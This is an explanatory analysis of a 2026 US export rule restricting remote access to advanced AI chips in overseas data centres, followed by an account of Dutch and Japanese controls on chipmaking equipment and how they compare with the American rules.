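The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the rule and directed the work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who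 had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to decide the licence applications.

### Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any of the five countries. Companies inside those countries also need one to transfer the chips to each other.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. Officials consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on its government. Malaysia's export permits and its plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports could help its companies. On paper, Malaysian buyers are still worse placed than Vietnamese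 or Saudi ones, because applications for Vietnam and Saudi Arabia carry a presumption of approval.

The requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. In return, BIS receives a monthly report on each exempt shipment, which covers:

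- every party to the deal, its role, and where the parent companies of the consignee and end user have their headquarters;
- the final destination and any end users other than the consignee;
- the control number, product name, TPP and quantity;
- the date of each export, reexport or transfer.

Greenberg Traurig and WilmerHale put this duty on the supplier, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it on the American recipient. A supplier relying on Katten's summary could assume that the recipient was filing.

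BIS receives a report only after the chips have left, so it cannot block a bad sale as it can when reviewing a licence application. American ownership also does not guarantee that a company is honest. A front company like the one in the Florida smuggling case might set up a subsidiary in Bangkok and try to claim the exemption, though the monthly reports would at least give investigators its name and the quantities.

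The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, without having to move them into a different country group.

BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It listed several possible responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
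- a lower status in the US export-control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

Import restrictions could be the most serious of these for a country that sells a lot to the United States, since they could hurt exporters who have never handled an AI chip. A downgrade matters most to Singapore, which could lose its place in A:6. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are in no A group, so a downgrade would probably put them in one of the D groups.

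### Why these five countries

BIS gave the same reason for all five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the rule, it made the stronger claim that the risk was "unacceptable".

The smuggling cases support that judgement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but the evidence for Indonesia is mostly indirect. According to National Law Review, Indonesia and the other three countries regularly appeared on lists of the top ten importers of AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Large imports mean there are chips to divert, but Indonesia could also have been building data centres for its own use or renting them to Chinese customers, a practice exporters regarded as lawful at the time.

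Brazil is the hardest to explain, but an earlier version of the list may offer a clue. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the planned rule would also cover Norway and South Africa. Norway was one of the 18 close partners that could have bought H100s freely under the worldwide rule of January 2025, so its inclusion would make little sense if officials were looking only for weak customs enforcement. They may also have been looking for places where foreign companies could build large data centres and rent them out. That would fit Brazil better, but it is a guess.

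The list also leaves out places that smugglers are known to have used. C4ADS found shipments of restricted chips passing through India, and prosecutors say many of the servers in the Supermicro case went through Taiwan. Locally owned companies in India, Taiwan and the Philippines can still buy H100s without a licence. Smugglers who can no longer buy easily in Kuala Lumpur could set up a front company in one of these places. The government could then add that place to the list, but only after it noticed the smuggling.

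### The data-centre control

The other main part of the rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies in every foreign country, including close partners such as Germany and Japan. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives or will give companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. As in the headquarters test, a company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

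Katten's list of D:5 countries for this purpose still includes Cambodia, which left the group in November 2025.

National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack containing 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

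With the newer B300, four racks are enough (4 × 3,888,000 = 15.6 million), and three are just under the limit at 11.7 million.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At up to 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt before cooling, or a twentieth of the older figure. The comparison is rough because the older figure applied to a whole facility, while the new threshold covers only the computing power that the covered customers can use. A data centre with 50,000 H100s is under the limit if its Chinese customers have access to only 500 of them.

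WilmerHale describes the limit as covering all the Chinese and other D:5 customers of a data centre together, while Katten writes as if it applied to a single company. An operator with two Chinese customers renting 8 million TPP each would be over the limit on WilmerHale's reading and under it on Katten's. WilmerHale's reading is the safer assumption, because the word "aggregate" and the plural "companies" both support it.

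### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The links can be digital or physical. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

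The rule does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unrelated operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten firms, 7,000 in total, without any firm crossing the limit. Chips scattered like this would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could run a finished model for many users. If the customer ran all ten sites as a single system, BIS might treat them as linked.

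The new control does not cover data centres in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review points out that a chip installed in Virginia has not been through any of these. A Chinese company that can no longer rent B300s in Malaysia could still ask an American provider to rent it the same chips in the United States, though US authorities can inspect that provider directly, which they cannot do in Malaysia.

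The control also covers some customers with no Chinese owners. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes customers that train AI models for a D:5 company, help to train them, or supply models to one. For example, a Japanese firm might rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka to train a model for a Shanghai carmaker. The seller of those chips would need a licence if it knew about the arrangement, even though the data centre and the seller's direct customer are both Japanese.

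The wording on supplying models is harder to apply. Taken literally, it could cover a European developer that trains a general-purpose model on a large rented cluster and later provides it to a bank in Beijing. The data centre's operator would then have to know about the customer's sales contracts as well as its owners.

### What sellers and data centres have to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so sellers will have to collect information on their customers' customers. BIS expects sellers to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on ownership and control, and to be able to hand them over.

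If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This applies even if the operator withholds the answer only because it promised its customers confidentiality, so the operator must either disclose who its customers are or lose its supply of chips.

Even when the answers are satisfactory and the shipment needs no licence, the seller must give the buyer notice that it will need a licence if it later uses the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to D:5 companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This makes it harder for buyers to claim that they did not know about the restriction.

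BIS can also impose the requirement on a particular company by an "is informed" notice, as it did with Nvidia in 2022.

### Chips that are already installed

A seller's checks are of little use if the data centre later changes its customers. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so the operator needs a licence. The duty applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that bought them second-hand and had no part in importing them.

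Data centres that were already supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to D:5 companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence to continue. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" here, though it seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold.

Ninety days is short because an operator must have received its licence by then. Nvidia said that BIS took more than half a year to review its H200 sales to China. An operator that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without an answer and have to decide whether to cut off its customer.

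### The exemption for recommendation systems

The data-centre control does not apply to computing power that a data centre supplies exclusively for "commercial recommender systems". These systems rank, filter or suggest products or content, for example by choosing the next video in an app. BIS said they did not pose the same threat to national security. Using the exemption still requires filing an online report with BIS.

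The definition excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. A Chinese shopping site could rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to decide which shoes to show each visitor, but it would lose the exemption if it also used some of those chips to write the product descriptions.

It is hard to check whether a customer's use qualifies for the exemption. The same H100 can rank products and train a language model on the same day, and an outside observer sees much the same electricity use in both cases. The exemption depends on customers being honest with the data centre, or on the operator being able to see what they run.

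### A Malaysian data centre with one Chinese customer

The control on data centres overlaps with the older headquarters test, which covers chips "for an entity" from Macau or a D:5 country. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said that the test also covers chips in a data centre where such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 per cent of the total computing power.

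Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor orders new B300s. Its only Chinese customer is a software company in Shenzhen that trains AI models, and its other customers are all Malaysian. The table shows four possible arrangements.

| B300s in the data centre | B300s rented to the Chinese customer | TPP rented | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 6.5 million | no | no (40%) |
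| 300 | 200 | 10.8 million | no | yes (67%) |
| 300 | 250 | 13.5 million | yes | yes (83%) |
| 1,000 | 300 | 16.2 million | yes | no (30%) |

The seller needs a licence in all four cases, because Malaysia is now a covered destination. What changes is how BIS is likely to treat the application:

- **120 of 300.** Only the destination requirement applies. BIS reviews the sale case by case.
- **200 of 300.** The Chinese customer is the main user, so on BIS's reading the chips are "for" a Chinese company. For chips as strong as the B300, that normally means a presumption of denial.
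- **250 of 300.** Both the older control and the new one apply, and the presumption of denial is the greater obstacle.
- **300 of 1,000.** The new control applies but the older one does not, so BIS decides case by case.

The customer in the last case has the most computing power, but the seller is more likely to get a licence than when the customer rents 200 chips from a small operator. A larger data centre can take on more Chinese business before the stricter test applies.

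If an American company owned the data centre, the destination requirement would no longer apply, but the other two controls would. WilmerHale stresses that the data-centre control has no exception for facilities that American companies run, although The Information had reported that the planned rule would exempt such facilities if they blocked users in embargoed countries. If the Shenzhen company rented through a Malaysian subsidiary, as the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 did, the subsidiary would count as Chinese because of its parent.

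If both operators' chips were instead already running before 19 November 2026, the one renting out 300 of its 1,000 chips has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The one renting out 200 of its 300 is below the new threshold, so the deadline does not clearly apply to it. But BIS's position is that the sale of its chips already needed a licence if the supplier knew at the time that a Chinese company would be the main user.

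### Had the older rule always covered renting?

BIS said in the November rule that the control on exports "for an entity" from a D:5 country "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that such a company receives or uses directly. According to BIS, the control also covers chips that a Chinese company buys for delivery to someone else, and chips for which the company is the main remote user. BIS told companies to report themselves if they were in breach of the requirement.

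The wording gives BIS some support, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant in ordinary English. National Law Review objects that the October 2023 rule did not expressly define the phrase to include computing power delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data-centre projects "contestable".

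BIS's own record is the best evidence against its claim. When BIS introduced the phrase in an October 2023 rule, it also asked cloud companies for their views on possible rules about overseas renting. It would have had less reason to ask if it thought the phrase already covered the largest tenants. In January 2026, *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) still said that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports.

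Companies also had reason to doubt that the headquarters requirement was still in force for the strongest chips. BIS had moved it into the worldwide licensing rule, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. The guidance confirmed that exports to companies from Macau or D:5 countries needed a licence wherever those companies were located. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), BIS added that the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. An operator with a large Chinese tenant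 could reasonably have taken that as permission to carry on until BIS said otherwise six months later.

Because of the dispute, companies that sold chips to Southeast Asian data centres between November 2023 and November 2026 have to decide whether to report themselves. Reporting means accepting that they broke a rule they may never have understood in this way, but staying silent risks a penalty if BIS's reading stands. The 50 per cent figure adds to the difficulty, because a seller in 2024 had no reason to ask whether a tenant would use more than half of a building.

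### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The user receives only the results of the computation.

The best defence of the new rule is that it controls chips rather than services. BIS has long required licences for exports based on how the buyer will use them, as in the 2022 supercomputer control. The new rule does the same when it requires a licence for a B300 that the buyer will use to serve Chinese customers, and BIS calls it a "logical extension" of its existing controls. The 2009 opinion concerned the service and did not address the earlier sale of the hardware.

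That argument works well for new shipments but less well for chips already in place. The EAR defines an in-country transfer to include a change of use, so BIS has some basis for requiring a licence when an operator takes on a large Chinese customer. But since the only change is who logs in, requiring a licence comes close to regulating the service itself.

The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. An operator that continues to serve the same customer with the same chips has not exported or transferred anything, or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The penalty BIS names, restrictions on future exports, avoids part of this problem because BIS plainly can refuse to license new chips. Most operators will need American chips again, so the penalty also gives them a strong reason to comply,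 whatever a court might decide.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control foreign users' remote access to items subject to the EAR, over the internet or through a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law.

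WilmerHale reports that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. That weakens any claim that BIS already had that authority, but doesn't settle the question. Agencies sometimes support legislation confirming a power they could arguably already use, because a clear statute is easier to defend in court. The bill would also go further than the November rule, since it concerns remote access in general, whereas section 744.24 is limited to AI chips and large amounts of computing power.

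### How companies and Congress responded

Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. The company has a commercial interest in remote access, because Chinese customers who rent chips in Malaysia create demand for its products there. Its argument resembles Huang's case for selling chips to China directly, but it is somewhat weaker for renting, because a Chinese company that loses its data centre in Johor would have to find chips elsewhere, and domestic chips are already in short supply.

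Chinese AI companies tried to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the rule came out, Reuters reported on 12 November. This may have gained them little, because the 90-day period covers data centres that were already supplying computing power before the rule. A contract signed in early November for chips not yet running may not qualify. Customers already using the chips can count on no more than 90 days unless BIS grants a licence.

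Nvidia has since announced further compliance measures, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Location checks would help against smuggling but would not reveal who was renting the chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts sales to them whatever share of their computing power goes to Chinese customers.

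Members of both parties in Congress wanted to go further. By 1 December they were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. One proposal, a revised version of the AI Overwatch Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or getting remote access to them. The November rule lets BIS license that access case by case. The bill would remove this discretion, which would settle the question of legal authority for those chips.

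## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

The United States could restrict AI chips largely alone, because American companies design most of the most powerful ones and US law applies to the factories in Taiwan that make them. Chipmaking machines were harder to restrict, because Chinese factories could replace American tools with tools from other countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen sell many of the other tools that a modern chip factory needs.

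The Dutch and Japanese rules cover chipmaking equipment, so they affect which chips China can make for itself. They do not affect whether a seller needs a US licence to send an H100 to Shanghai, even if the chip ships from Rotterdam.

### EUV and DUV lithography

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths generally allow finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter for the controls use 193 nanometres, and the best are "immersion" models, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

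A factory without EUV can still make very small features by exposing the same layer several times. Each new pattern has to line up almost exactly with the last one, so alignment matters as much as resolution. The controls use a measure of alignment called overlay, the error when one machine prints a pattern over another it printed earlier.

For resolution, the Dutch regulation uses this formula:

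resolution = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It is about 1.35 for an immersion machine, which gives 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres, and 0.93 for a good "dry" machine, which gives about 52 nanometres. The Dutch and Japanese limit is 45 nanometres, so immersion machines can fall under the controls, but dry machines using 193-nanometre light do not.

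### From the EUV licence to the understanding of January 2023

Dutch exporters needed a licence for EUV machines before any of the recent rules, because the Wassenaar Arrangement already listed them. The Dutch government at first allowed ASML to send one to a Chinese customer, but in 2019, after the Trump administration lobbied against the sale, it declined to renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine. ASML had still not sent any EUV machine to China by November 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting.

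The most precise deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines were not on the Wassenaar list. After BIS restricted American equipment in October 2022, the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding on 27 January 2023, but their governments did not publish it. ASML said it understood that the agreement covered advanced chipmaking technology, including some lithography machines, and that the governments still had to write it into law.

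The Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant to describe their rules as a favour to the United States. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, mentioned talks with international partners as one reason for acting but did not mention an agreement in her letter to parliament of 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). Her Japanese counterpart, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that Japan was following the American rule and said its measures were different, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls.

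Other accounts put more weight on the American request. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that Japan had aligned itself with the United States. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) attributes the change to talks among the three countries on further restricting exports to China. Nishimura was right that the Japanese rule differed from the American one, but this difference does not show that Japan would have acted when it did without the talks.

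### Japan's 23 items

Japan's trade ministry, METI, published its draft for comment on 31 March 2023 and the final text on 23 May. The rule took effect on 23 July. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) says the aim was to prevent military use of the equipment, supplementing the Wassenaar list and taking account of other countries' latest controls. It lists 23 types of equipment by stage of production:

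- **Cleaning** (3 items), such as machines that remove impurities in a vacuum.
- **Deposition** (11), machines that add thin layers of material to the wafer.
- **Heat treatment** (1), to close gaps inside those layers.
- **Lithography** (4): immersion DUV machines, machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV, protective covers for EUV masks, and the equipment that makes the covers.
- **Etching** (3), including machines for three-dimensional transistors.
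- **Inspection** (1), for EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

METI also controlled the technology for designing or making these machines, and software designed for using most of them.

Japan's rule applies to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes in response to press reports that it was aimed at China. But the licensing procedure depends on the destination. For 42 countries and regions, exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many contracts at once. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* explains that exporters qualify by running a well-established internal system for checking exports. For about 160 other countries, including China, exporters must apply for a licence for each transaction.

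According to CISTEC, METI based its list of 42 on the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaving out Japan itself and Russia and adding Taiwan and Singapore. China has never been a member, so it fell into the stricter category without METI having to name it. Nishimura said this was not a ban, and that METI could approve a sale if there was no risk of military use.

Japan's controls on deposition equipment went further than the American ones. CISTEC calculated that a single entry on the Japanese list covered more than 95 per cent of the deposition equipment that BIS had controlled in October 2022. Most of the other deposition entries covered machines that the American list did not yet include.

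### The Dutch regulation of 2023

The Dutch regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), appeared in the official gazette on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It covers exports from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the European Union. The listed equipment included the more precise immersion DUV machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, covers for EUV masks and the equipment for making those covers. The list also included specially designed parts, software, and the technology needed to develop, make or use the machines.

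Besides ASML, the new rules affected ASM International, a separate Dutch company that makes deposition equipment, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

Schreinemacher preferred an international control, but she wrote in her letter that agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement was unlikely because Russia could block it. The Netherlands would still submit a proposal there. Meanwhile, it would use a provision of EU law that lets a member state control extra goods on grounds of public security or human rights.

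An exporter has to tell the authorities who will receive the machine, who will use it and where it will end up. The government then weighs each application against three aims:

1. keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military ones;
2. avoiding undesirable long-term dependencies;
3. keeping the Netherlands' technological lead.

The Dutch government considers the country of destination when it assesses a licence application. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral", which is accurate for the licence requirement but not for the licensing decision. The government can reach different decisions on orders from a company in Taiwan and a company in China, even if both want the same machine for the same purpose.

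The government expected about 24 applications at first and 20 a year after that. With so few applications, officials can examine each one closely and have little need for a published presumption of approval or denial.

The Dutch government can also withdraw a licence on foreign-policy or security grounds. At the beginning of 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of its immersion models, affecting a small number of customers in China. This is one of the few public signs of how the government used its discretion.

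### September 2024: the two lists meet

In 2023, Japan's controls on DUV machines were much broader than the Dutch ones. Japan covered immersion machines regardless of overlay, while the Netherlands covered only those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML could therefore sell China a somewhat older model without a new Dutch licence, whereas Nikon, its Japanese competitor, would have needed METI's permission to sell a comparable one.

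The two governments removed the difference within a day of each other. From 7 September 2024, the Dutch list also covered machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). From 8 September, Japan limited its entry to machines with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less. Japan made the change to create a level playing field, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024).

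| Overlay of an immersion DUV machine | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 | Both, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 nm | covered | covered | covered |
| 2.0 nm | covered | not covered | covered |
| 3.0 nm | covered | not covered | not covered |

The alignment extended beyond lithography. In the same month, both governments lowered a temperature threshold for equipment that deposits certain metals one atomic layer at a time, so that the controls cover machines whose raw-material container works above 30 °C instead of 45 °C. They are unlikely to have chosen such a specific change independently. They may have agreed the figures together, or both may have taken them from the American list, where BIS had already used the 2.4-nanometre limit. Either way, the match is better evidence of continuing coordination than anything the three governments have said about January 2023.

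Since October 2023, BIS had required US licences to send ASML's older 1970i and 1980i machines to certain Chinese factories. Under the Dutch change, ASML had to apply to the Dutch government instead after September 2024. The government expected nine applications at first and five a year after that. It said it would judge them case by case and that this was "not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

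### Measurement tools and later changes

Chip factories need to find defects and measure alignment during production, because an error in one layer can ruin all the later ones. From 1 April 2025 the Dutch list included equipment for both tasks, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). The entries cover certain systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and some that measure overlay (the alignment between layers) to within 0.5 nanometres.

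The same extension added more deposition and cleaning machines and two items that affect lithography machines already in use: equipment that raises the number of wafers a controlled machine can process per hour by at least 1 per cent, and software that uses computer models to optimise the patterns on DUV masks. A Chinese factory could still run machines it had bought before the controls, but ASML now needed a licence to send it these improvements.

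In November 2025 the European Commission added many of the items on the Dutch list to the EU's common list, which applies in all 27 member states. The Netherlands then removed them from its own list with effect from 15 November (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). EU rules had already let other member states adopt a national control, but none had ever done so when Schreinemacher wrote to parliament in 2023, and she doubted that countries without a relevant industry would see a reason to.

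| Moved to the EU list | Still on the Dutch list |
|---|---|
| immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | immersion DUV machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| covers for EUV masks | equipment that speeds up controlled lithography machines |
| three of the deposition and crystal-growth items | the other deposition items, cleaning equipment |
| | measurement and inspection equipment, mask software |

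The move matters for goods that pass through another member state. The Dutch regulation does not require a licence to send a machine from Veldhoven, where ASML is based, to Germany. Until November 2025, whether a later export from Germany to Asia needed a licence depended on German and EU rules. The same gap remains for items still controlled only by the Dutch list. ASML would probably notice if a lithography machine changed hands, because its engineers install and maintain the machines, but smaller tools and parts are easier to resell. The Dutch list does not appear to have changed again by the end of November 2026.

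Japan has kept revising its wider list of sensitive goods. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) describes amendments on "important and emerging technologies" that took effect on 28 May 2025. METI's *輸出貿易管理令等の改正の概要について* (2025) describes a second set, most of which applied from 14 February 2026, that also changed the rules for some bulk licences. Both sets were general updates, not a repeat of the 2023 equipment package.

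### Country-neutral and country-named controls

The table shows what the rules in force since September 2024 require of a supplier selling an immersion DUV machine with an overlay of 2.0 nanometres, and whether the buyer's location is on the country list that BIS uses for equipment.

| Buyer's location | Sale from the Netherlands | Sale from Japan | On the US list (Macau and D:5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
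| Germany | no licence | bulk licence possible | no |
| Singapore | licence | bulk licence possible | no |
| Malaysia | licence | individual licence | no |
| Macau | licence | individual licence | yes |
| China | licence | individual licence | yes |

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had to amend its rule to include Macau, as BIS did with its AI chip rule in January 2023, and a front company in Kuala Lumpur cannot escape review just because Malaysia is missing from a list. The drawback is that suppliers also need licences for sales that raise no concern, such as a Dutch exporter's sale to a factory in Taiwan.

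The paperwork is manageable for chipmaking equipment because there are few machines, sellers and buyers. The worldwide rule of January 2025 applied a similar principle to AI chips, but it would have produced far more paperwork because chips pass through distributors in large numbers.

Naming countries helps exporters because BIS publishes its review policy alongside its list. An American supplier can see in advance that it will probably not get a licence to supply an advanced factory in China. The Dutch and Japanese rules don't include this information, and they let the ministries become stricter or more lenient without announcing it.

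The three systems also differ in what they cover after the sale and outside the country.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | listed equipment, plus any item subject to the EAR for advanced chip factories in covered countries | listed lithography, deposition, cleaning and measurement equipment, with parts, software and technology | 23 types of equipment, with related software and technology |
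| Destinations | Macau and D:5 countries | everywhere outside the EU | everywhere, with bulk licences for 42 countries and regions |
| Review | mostly presumption of denial | case by case | bulk or individual licence, depending on risk of military use |
| Servicing | US persons need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories, with some exemptions | licence for exporting controlled parts, software and technology | licence for exporting controlled software and technology |
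| Reach abroad | some foreign-made equipment and the work of US persons, with exemptions for allies | exports from the Netherlands | exports from Japan |

The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules differ most from the US rules on servicing, because neither forbids repairs as such. A Dutch engineer can maintain an ASML machine in Shanghai, though ASML may need a licence for a controlled part or for the technical information the work requires.

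Unlike BIS, the Dutch and Japanese governments also do not continue to control a machine through later resales. A Dutch export licence can set conditions on where a machine ends up and how the buyer uses it, but only if the original export needed a licence.

### Why the allies stopped short of American policy

Part of the explanation is legal, because the Netherlands relied on an EU provision about public security and human rights and had to justify its controls on those grounds. According to the gazette text, the advanced chips these machines produce can make a "crucial contribution" (in translation) to certain military applications, and developers of weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction can use them. In its letter to parliament, the government had also named technological leadership as an aim, much as Sullivan had for the United States, but the regulation itself is justified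 on security grounds. Japan's law likewise refers to international peace and security.

These grounds make it easier to control a type of machine than to cut off a country. Officials can still take a tougher line on China, because they decide each case and can refuse. Neutral wording may also have helped under trade law, because a requirement covering every destination is harder to challenge as discriminatory, and China had opened a WTO dispute over the American controls in December 2022. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government gave this as a reason.

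Trade with China was another constraint on Dutch controls. IO+ reports that China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and that more than 300 of the company's machines operate there. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing them could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, though the company has an interest in stressing such losses while governments consider a ban. American equipment makers also sold heavily to China, so trade exposure alone cannot explain why Washington went further. It may have done so because the Dutch industry depends much more on one company, and because Washington had already restricted its own suppliers and wanted their competitors to share the losses.

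Both allies also had to consider retaliation. Three days after the Dutch regulation appeared, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making semiconductors. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, lists the Chinese measure as potentially related to the Dutch one. The timing supports a link, but China could also have been responding to American and Japanese controls, and it would have needed some time to prepare its measure. Either way, the risk of retaliation gave Dutch officials a practical reason to describe their rule as neutral and limited.

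The minister, Schreinemacher, presented the order's narrow scope as deliberate, saying the government had drafted it "as precisely as possible" to avoid disrupting chip production worldwide. That is plausible for 2023, when the list was short. The extensions of 2024 and 2025 suggest that the first version left out machines the government later considered a security risk. In 2024 it justified adding less precise DUV machines by saying they could also help make chips with advanced military uses.

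### What sales to China show

The controls did not reduce ASML's sales to China at first. China's share of the company's revenue was about 14 per cent in 2022, roughly a quarter in 2023 and more than a third in 2024. Similarly, about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China in early 2024, after METI's rule had taken effect.

Several things other than a failure of the controls could explain this result. Some older DUV machines were outside the Dutch limits in 2023, and Computable reported that ASML did not expect the new rule to change its forecast for that year. Chinese factories were also adding capacity to make ordinary chips, such as those in cars and appliances, and the governments had not set out to stop this. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders that it could fill when customers elsewhere postponed theirs.

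Buyers also had a reason to order early. The Japanese rule took effect almost four months after the first draft, and the Dutch rule nearly six months after the letter to parliament. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese memory-chip makers, have stockpiled enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion. Public sales figures do not separate machines bought early from those bought for immediate use.

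China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen, and the company expects it to be around 20 per cent in 2026 (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Sales to China have changed less in euros than as a share of the total, because sales elsewhere have grown quickly. Quell reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, driven by demand for AI.

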